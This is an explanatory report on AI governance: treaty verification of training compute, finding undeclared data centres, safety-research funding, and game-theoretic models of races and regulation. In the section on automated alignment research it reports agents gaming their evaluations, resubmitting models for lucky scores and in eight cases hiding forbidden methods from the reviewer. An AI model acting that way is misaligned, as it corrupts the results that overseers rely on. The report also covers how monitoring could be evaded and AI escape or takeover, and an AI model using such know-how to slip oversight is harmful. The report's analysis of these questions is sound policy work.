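To check one stretch of training, the inspectors start from the saved model Wᵢ and train it for k steps on the recorded data. They compare their result, W′ᵢ₊ₖ, with the copy the developer saved at that point, Wᵢ₊ₖ. The stretch passes if the distance between the two, ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖, is less than a tolerance ε that allows for hardware noise. The inspectors do this on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so they can learn whether the run broke a rule without taking away the model or the data.

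Shavit also estimated the staff this would take. He assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching an illegal run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP would raise the number of inspectors to about 2,300.

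Catching a training run 30 days after it ends may be too late, because by then the developer has the model and can copy it without leaving a trace. Shavit proposes setting the inspection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit and sampling chips continuously, which requires even more inspectors. The draft treaty avoids much of this problem by keeping inspectors on site.

Shavit's method also had serious gaps when he proposed it. Nobody had a provably secure way to verify a transcript, and researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier version of the check. There was no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other heavy computation, such as simulating the climate.

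### Accounting for all the compute

Checking declared runs is only part of the job. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the whole task into four checks:

- the developer did the work it declared;
- that work follows the rules;
- the known data centres did no other large jobs;
- there are no large data centres that nobody declared.

A cheater has to evade only one of these checks, so the scheme is about as reliable as the weakest one. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence that could each support all four checks: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. A power meter and a whistleblower fail for different reasons, so combining these sources should work better than combining safeguards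 that share a weakness.

Whistleblower schemes, interviews and spying could start soon, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical sources of evidence until engineers have built the equipment and tried hard to break it.

The draft treaty's low limit makes the third check difficult. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the declared jobs add up to 9 × 10²⁴, the missing 10²⁴ is a tenth of the total, and inspectors should notice. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the same 10²⁴ is 1 per cent of the month's work. Baker and colleagues warn that small jobs could fall within a sensor's margin of error. They designed their scheme for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, whereas 1,000 H100s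 could reach the treaty's limit in one month. Until the technology improves, inspectors would therefore have to watch large data centres closely or insist that some chips be switched off.

### How inspectors would check research

Algorithmic progress would undermine a cap on training unless the treaty also limited research. But research leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help check such limits, but doesn't settle which research to ban. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that declare themselves, five target the use of monitored chips, and three aim to stop capable models and methods from spreading.

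Suppose an engineer at a former frontier developer thinks of a more efficient way to train models, which the treaty forbids her to pursue. An AI system scans the company's code and experiment logs and reports only suspected violations to inspectors, to protect trade secrets. If she asks a model running in a monitored data centre for help, another program checks the conversation. She might test the idea on a few chips of her own, but a large training run would require a monitored cluster, where inspectors compare the code with the list of approved methods.

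A colleague might also report her. Scher suggests large rewards, modelled on an American scheme that offers financial whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants from authoritarian countries could receive asylum for themselves and their families.

The treaty's weak point is that a researcher could still experiment secretly on a few chips of her own. Scher cites an earlier study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The treaty would leave clusters with up to twice that much power unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. But many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, so a secret project would still need more computing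 power to find out which of its ideas worked at that scale.

The current shortage of experts helps inspectors. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. He guesses that criminalizing this research would cut the total effort to 1–10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. Companies and investors mostly obey the law, and few researchers would risk prison.

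AI could remove this advantage, because once a model can do the research by itself, a secret project needs chips and a copy of the model but hardly any people who might expose it. Members could restrict chips to running approved models, but Scher says that nobody can yet reliably show that a model is incapable of research. The treaty would therefore work much better if governments adopted it before such models existed.

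### Finding data centres that nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines where enforcement would fail first. It divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing prohibited use of monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips outside them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two to stay manageable even if the training limit is lowered, because inspectors can have a facility's power cut off and governments can watch the few factories that make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips, however, becomes harder as illegal projects get smaller.

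The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of the largest data centres located only 15 per cent of the chips. It attributes about 1.1 million of the untraced chips to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The worldwide total is twice what Shavit assumed. If these chips were as fast as the ones in his calculation, his method would need about 4,700 inspectors to enforce the treaty's limit.

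A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, so satellites can usually find it. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from other commercial buildings. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts, and only 335 to 1,325 use more than 10.

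The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need for two training runs, at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding an undeclared cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | High |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Uncertain |
| 100 | 290 days | 80 years | Low |
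| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | Low, but the treaty allows it |

A cluster just too small to detect reliably could perform about 10²⁶ operations in a year. Satellites and power records might therefore be enough to enforce a cap of 10²⁶, the threshold in the American laws, but not one of 10²⁴. To enforce the stricter cap, governments would also need complete sales records, honest declarations and people willing to report violations.

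These odds assume that nobody is trying to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a state trying to hide one might be able to conceal a site with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger figure would be difficult to conceal. They also stress that their estimates are uncertain. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study based on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after they found a violation.

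### A limit that wears away

Any fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate, based on past trends, that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which now needs 290 days to train a model with that capability, would need less than four days.

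Progress could also be faster, for instance if AI systems did more of the research. If the compute needed fell each year to a sixth of the previous year's level, the same capability would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP after four years. The 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored could do that much computation in under five months.

The average yearly fall in the compute needed for training is only a rough guide to future progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Other improvements help large models much more than small ones, so they may do little for a secret project with few chips. But a treaty that would be safe at the average rate of progress could still fail after one unexpected discovery.

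The same arithmetic applies to ordinary laws. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third every year, a law that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP will stop covering new models as capable as today's best almost as soon as developers adopt the better methods. After four years, training such a model could take nearly a hundred times less compute than the threshold. The European Commission could lower its threshold in response, but the official responsible under the FRONTIER Act could not.

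The treaty's technical body could lower its limits too, but with each reduction inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Baker and colleagues conclude that probably no limit on a specific capability can last indefinitely. They think monitoring the most advanced projects can give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

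How long the treaty would delay dangerous AI depends mainly on its research ban, which is also the hardest part to check. At the usual rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold in about four years. If the ban slowed progress to a tenth of its usual pace, the same drop would take about 42 years, which might be long enough to solve alignment.

### Costs and dangers of the treaty itself

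Even if inspectors could enforce the treaty, it might not be worth having. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would deprive people of useful AI. Existing models and approved medical systems would stay available, but nobody could build a better general-purpose model that might help to cure diseases or make poor countries richer. They reply that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that no other industry would be allowed to take such a risk.

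That reply is convincing if the 10 per cent is roughly right. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can estimate such a probability, and a halt of several decades would sacrifice a great deal for little added safety if the true figure were tiny. A shorter halt would sacrifice less, but might end before researchers had solved the problem. The draft leaves the length open and would let governments lift the restrictions once alignment research had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that the methods worked.

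Another objection is that the treaty would concentrate power. Governments would know where nearly all the advanced chips are and could switch them off, and officials would read researchers' code and question them about their work. Scher warns in his study of research limits that a repressive government could use the same measures against critics. He and his colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, with little public oversight.

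This comparison assumes that someone would otherwise build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. If superintelligence is far off, people would be accepting the surveillance for little benefit. Baker and colleagues suggest safeguards that would be useful in either case. Monitoring could exempt small users, equipment could report only whether a developer had complied, and a shutdown could require several parties' approval.

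Another difficulty is that few governments want a rival's inspectors in their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to inspect each other's nuclear arms, and the treaty against chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none has ever used that right. The draft treaty would allow less physical access to facilities that matter for national security and rely more on automated monitoring. That makes the treaty easier to accept, but inspectors would have the least access to the sites where a government could most easily run a secret project.

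Countries outside the agreement would have no vote on rules that two great powers might enforce against them. Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues point out that with superintelligence, a single such failure could be fatal. They propose stronger enforcement, but attacking another country's data centres could start a war. Baker and colleagues list military strikes among the possible responses to a violation, and hope that the threat of strikes would make them unnecessary.

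A member could also withdraw from the treaty. Because the treaty would keep the world's chips in working order, a country with 100,000 H100s could then complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. If members instead destroyed their chips and dismantled the chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give the others time to react. Scher and colleagues rejected that option because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

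Even full compliance would not rule out a gradual takeover, because existing models would stay in use.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

No such treaty is possible without the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Baker and colleagues found that both had backed away from stricter rules partly because they feared falling behind.

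After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Neither measure limits training or allows inspections of data centres. But Scher and colleagues expect countries to approach the treaty they propose in stages, starting with transparency and steps to build trust, and an incident channel would fit that first stage.

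A treaty would let China have chips under inspection, whereas the bills that congressional leaders added to the defence package in December would deny it more chips and chipmaking tools. But Shavit suggests, as do Baker and colleagues, that reliable inspections could replace some export bans, because the United States could sell chips to China and check how they were used. China would then have a reason to admit inspectors, and American chipmakers would have a reason to support the agreement, though Washington would still need to trust the inspections more than it trusts a ban.

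Some preparation could start without a treaty. Shavit proposes that companies publish fingerprints of their training transcripts and help one another practise checking them. Baker and colleagues recommend trial programmes in which companies or government institutes test the monitoring equipment while other experts try to defeat it. They think a terrorist attack or a near miss involving AI could make rival governments cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. It would be late to start developing the equipment then, because Scher and colleagues cite estimates that secure monitoring features in chips are two to five years away.

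## Spending on safety research, from OpenAI's 2023 pledge to now

Laws, audits and treaties can at most delay a dangerous model. Someone also has to work out how to build a safe one, which takes people, money and a lot of compute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute for this research. By most accounts it delivered only a small part of that.

### The 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI said it had no way to control a superintelligent system, because its methods relied on human supervision and people couldn't reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves. It aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. Over that period, the work would receive a fifth of the compute OpenAI had already secured.

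OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. To find out whether they could trust it, the researchers would use other AI systems to help check its work, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected the misalignment.

The 20 per cent pledge was ambiguous. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said that nobody had explained how to calculate the figure. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, a promise of 20 per cent in every year would have given the team 20,000 chips throughout. A promise of 5 per cent a year for four years would have given it 5,000. The pledge could also have meant 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth,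 in which case OpenAI could have supplied very little until July 2026 and still claimed to be on track.

The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its compute had tripled every year, 20,000 chips would have fallen from a fifth of the total in the first year to less than 1 per cent in the fourth. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work towards the promise.

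### What the team received

Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 per cent. It had a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Tech Brew cites a New Yorker report that put the share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't answer his questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had struggled for compute.

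The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, less than a year after announcing it.

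Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI moved the safety researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them separate. That could help, because a safety researcher working beside the people training the next model can influence it early. But it also makes safety work harder to count, and Holmes thinks critics have good reason to doubt that the new structure will prioritize safety.

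OpenAI did not replace the team with a similar one. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2024 that they would rely on rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones. Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew.

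A better pledge would specify the number of chip-hours per quarter and who gets them, so that an auditor could check it against the company's compute records. If a large developer included such a pledge in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, the state could enforce it. But if the pledge covered 20,000 chips, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the maximum fine for a violation (about $1 million) would equal the cost of only about one day of the promised compute.

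### What the spending figures count

More recent pledges are hard to compare because they cover different things. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyberdefence. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the pledge as subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools. Better-defended computers would make it harder for a model to escape, but the money doesn't pay for alignment research. The value of the subsidy also depends on prices OpenAI sets.

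Nvidia's pledge in October was closer to safety research. The company promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing capacity over five years to work on the safety and security of AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). A university could use it to run experiments but not to pay the people who design them.

Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The company says it will keep safety ahead of capability. Its investors may regard all of the money as safety spending, but someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence yet would say it funds the race to build it.

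Governments spend much less. The American testing centre has $10 million a year, and Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly $60 million to $80 million, which pays for both model testing and research. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with about £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

Foundations pay for much of the independent work. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. She also reports that a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. That money may never arrive, and Coefficient Giving supports other causes too. Relying on it would also tie the budgets of independent safety groups to the share prices of companies they are supposed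 to criticise.

By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of it pays for data centres and the equipment in them. The two government institutes and Nvidia's pledge together come to at most $140 million a year, or about $1 for every $5,000 of that capital spending. The $140 million leaves out what AI developers spend on their own safety teams, which is probably the largest part of safety spending. There is no standard way to count that work, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. But even if the true total were a hundred times the $140 million, it would be about 2 per cent of the four companies' capital spending.

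### What it would be worth to remove the risk

Economists can estimate how much safety is worth from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. US agencies use roughly this figure when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same $10 million figure to AI. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, removing that risk is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. This is more than the United States' annual GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it is $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of GDP per person. Jones points out that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of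 death was around 0.3 per cent.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which spending may not achieve. A programme that cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would be worth $10,000 a person. With only a one-in-ten chance of working, it would be worth $1,000.

Jones builds this into a model in which society spends a share of its income every year until the danger arrives. If people spend x, the remaining risk is

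δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In his main case, the risk is 1 per cent and arrives in ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best level of spending changes a lot with the assumptions.

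| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Under some assumptions, the best policy is to spend nothing. As an approximation, Jones multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the years available, and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, even the first dollar spent saves less than a dollar. In the main case the result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the result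 would be 0.6 and spending would not be worthwhile.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values from ranges he considered reasonable, such as a risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

These results depend on ranges that Jones had to choose himself. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the figures for the risk, since they think nobody can estimate it. The figures for the effect of spending are just as uncertain, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of alignment research lowers the chance of a takeover. Spending also can't increase the risk in this model, whereas real safety spending might pay for discoveries that make AI more capable.

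There are also practical limits to how much money safety research could use. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, several thousand times the budget of the British institute. If 50,000 researchers shared it, a number in line with Scher's estimate of the worldwide talent pool, each would have almost $6 million a year to spend. Much of that could go on compute, but a sudden increase on that scale would probably lead to a lot of waste. Jones makes a good case for spending much more than now, but a weaker one for any particular share of GDP.

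### Why companies may spend too little

A company pays the full cost of its precautions but gets only a small part of the benefit, because a catastrophe would also harm everyone else. Jones therefore asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. A 1 per cent levy on the four technology companies' planned capital spending would raise about $7 billion a year.

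Competition makes the problem worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

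A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between the teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1-in-n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

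s = μ/(en)

The teams take full precautions if μ, the importance of ability relative to cutting corners, is larger than their hostility (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). Otherwise, safety falls as hostility or the number of teams grows, and rises as ability matters more.

With e = 1 and μ = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
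|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of rivals' abilities is dangerous here because a team can work out how many precautions it can take and still win. When every team knows the others' abilities, the leader takes precautions equal to its lead divided by e. If it leads by 0.3 and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, because with more precautions a rival could overtake it. Anthropic's current policy has a similar logic, since the company no longer pledges to pause when its safeguards are inadequate if it lacks a significant lead.

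Extra teams don't always raise the risk. Suppose each team knows only its own ability, hostility is moderate (e = 0.5) and ability matters a great deal (μ = 5). The chance of disaster then falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model leaves out regulators, customers and the possibility that safety work improves a product. It also assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release one AI model after another. The result about information is not an argument against safety inspections, because it concerns information about each team's capabilities rather than its precautions. But companies can learn from published test scores how close their rivals are.

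In this model, if a regulator could make every team keep its safety at 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall to 10 per cent and the most able team would still win. No team would choose that level alone if it expected its rivals to choose a lower one. A company therefore has a reason to support a compulsory minimum of safety spending even if it won't commit to one by itself.

### Buying research from machines

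Money will buy more safety research if AI can do some of the work, as OpenAI planned in 2023. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in a document:

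1. Four agents surveyed the published research on a fault.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring program rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. Each agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

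The best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. They also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

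An agent still cost only about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips they trained on, while one researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200. If the agents' work proved as useful for dangerous faults, a safety budget would go much further than Jones could have assumed.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct ten faults in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. This is close to OpenAI's original idea of using a weaker system to align a stronger one. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, the trial measured only those ten faults. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic tried an automated researcher's best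 method on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no statistically significant improvement.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported as its best. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

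### Knowing when the problem is solved

All ten faults already had good tests, so the agents could tell whether they were making progress. A new or very rare fault may have no test. Other faults may appear only when agents work for days, as they did before the Hugging Face breach, and a 30-minute training run with a quick test is unlikely to reveal them. Experiments on those faults would take much longer, so Chen and colleagues fear that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

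*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many questions in alignment research have answers that people can't easily check, such as whether a set of experiments justifies releasing a model. Reviewers can approve wrong answers to these questions, so training an AI on their approval won't make it reliable. It could make the same mistake throughout its work without anyone noticing, or draw a false conclusion from correct results. Developers could instead train it on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to the harder ones, or divide hard questions into parts that people can check.

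In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. Agreement among experts is better evidence than a company's own word, but the experts can all be wrong, and no number of passed tests can prove that a model has no serious faults left.

Some of the money should therefore go to better ways of measuring the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict new faults from those of earlier models, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a fault into a realistic test. These would give people and automated researchers more faults to work on before a model becomes powerful enough for those faults to matter, though they wouldn't prove that a model is safe.

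## Whether customers, investors and voters reward safe developers

Many people expect AI developers to stay safe because they need the public's trust. Businesses give AI models access to their code and their customers' data, so a developer whose models break into other people's computers should lose sales to more careful rivals, worry its investors and lead voters to demand stricter rules. If this works, it could restrain even companies that no safety law covers. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports a similar strategy from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who aims "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

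### A game with three players

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models the problem as a game. A user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI product, a developer decides whether to follow the safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. Over many rounds, players copy whoever is doing better in the same role, so they needn't be perfectly rational.

A safe product gives its user a benefit B. An unsafe one gives εB, where ε is at most 1 and is negative if the product does the user more harm than good. The developer earns S from a sale and pays c to make the product safe. If it sells an unsafe product and the regulator enforces the rules, it pays a penalty u. The regulator receives funding F when the user adopts AI. It spends k on enforcement and a further v when it punishes someone. If the user adopts the product, the payoffs are:

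| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | B | S − c | F − k |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | B | S − c | F |
| Unsafe | Enforces | εB | S − u | F − k − v |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | εB | S | F |

If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer still pays c and an enforcing regulator still pays k.

The regulator gets the same funding whether it enforces or not, so enforcement only costs it money. Let x be the share of users who trust AI, y the share of developers who are safe and z the share of regulators who enforce. On average, enforcing changes a regulator's payoff by

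−k − x(1 − y)v

This is below zero whatever the users and developers do, so a regulator always gains by not enforcing.

A developer earns S from a trusting user whether the product is safe or not. Safety costs it c every time, and helps only by avoiding the penalty, which requires both a trusting user and an enforcing regulator. The chance of meeting both is xz, so the developer complies only if

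uxz > c

Suppose safety costs 1 and the penalty is 2. If 80 per cent of users trust AI and 80 per cent of regulators enforce, the expected penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28, and the developer complies. At 70 per cent each, the expected penalty is 0.98, and the developer saves money by skipping the safety work.

Since regulators gain by not enforcing, z falls towards zero, and then no penalty is large enough to keep developers building safe AI. Users' choices depend on ε. Everyone ends up using unsafe AI if it is still better for them than no AI, and nobody uses AI if it is worse.

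### Giving the regulator a reason to enforce

A government could pay regulators a bonus for each unsafe developer they catch, but the bonuses stop when developers behave safely. Suppose all users trust AI, enforcement costs 0.5, and each catch earns the regulator 1.5 after the cost of punishment. Enforcement is then worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Below that, regulators enforce less, and developers cut corners again until enforcement becomes worthwhile.

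Alalawi and colleagues get a better result when users check the regulator's record and refuse AI if it is bad, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. If all developers are safe, enforcing changes the regulator's payoff by Fx − k, where F is its funding, x is the share of users willing to trust a regulator with a good record, and k is the cost of enforcement. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, the regulator gains from enforcing if x is more than one in eight. The developer's condition for complying is still uxz > c, but z, the rate of enforcement, is now close to 1. A developer with a safety cost of 1 and a penalty of 2 therefore complies if more than half of users trust AI.

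This solution fails if enforcement is expensive. At a cost of 5, the regulator would spend more on enforcement than the funding it was trying to keep. Testing frontier models takes a lot of compute and scarce experts, so the real cost could be high. The solution also requires users to know the regulator's record, but the American testing centre has stopped publishing its results.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play the same three roles. Overall, conditional trust made developers and regulators less cooperative, although the results differed between the two models tested, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Language models' choices are weak evidence about people, but a real regulator might also have little reason to improve if it expected the public to distrust it anyway.

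The game also doesn't let users switch to a safer rival, a choice that the argument from public trust depends on. They can only adopt AI or refuse it.

### When checking costs money

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who can check the product themselves. A user and a developer interact repeatedly, and each check reduces the user's payoff. Some users always adopt AI and some never do. Others check every round and stop using a product if it turns out to be unsafe. A fourth group checks only occasionally after several good rounds. Regulation enters the model only as a fixed penalty for unsafe developers.

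The analysis finds three simple outcomes that can last:

- Nobody uses AI, and developers make unsafe products. This is stable if an unsafe product harms its user.
- Everybody uses unsafe AI. This is stable if an unsafe product still benefits its user and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everybody uses safe AI. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

Checking influences which of these outcomes a society reaches. In one of the paper's examples, a developer earns 4 in each of ten rounds, safety costs 0.5 a round and the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1. With a user who never checks, an unsafe developer makes 3.9 a round and a safe one makes 3.5. With a user who checks, the unsafe developer loses the customer after one sale and averages 0.39 a round. If everyone starts out willing to adopt AI, safety becomes the better choice once about 11 per cent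 of users check, so a small share of customers can protect the rest even when the penalty is tiny.

But only the vigilant customers pay for the checks, so each of them is tempted to stop. In simulations with the same penalty, developers kept their products safe when checks were cheap. When a check cost an eighth of what a safe product was worth to the customer, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost a quarter, customers stopped checking, developers neglected safety, and customers then stopped using AI.

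A programmer can easily check whether code written by a model runs. But professional auditors can't yet tell whether the model would escape if it had the chance, so an ordinary customer has no practical way to check for the danger of a takeover.

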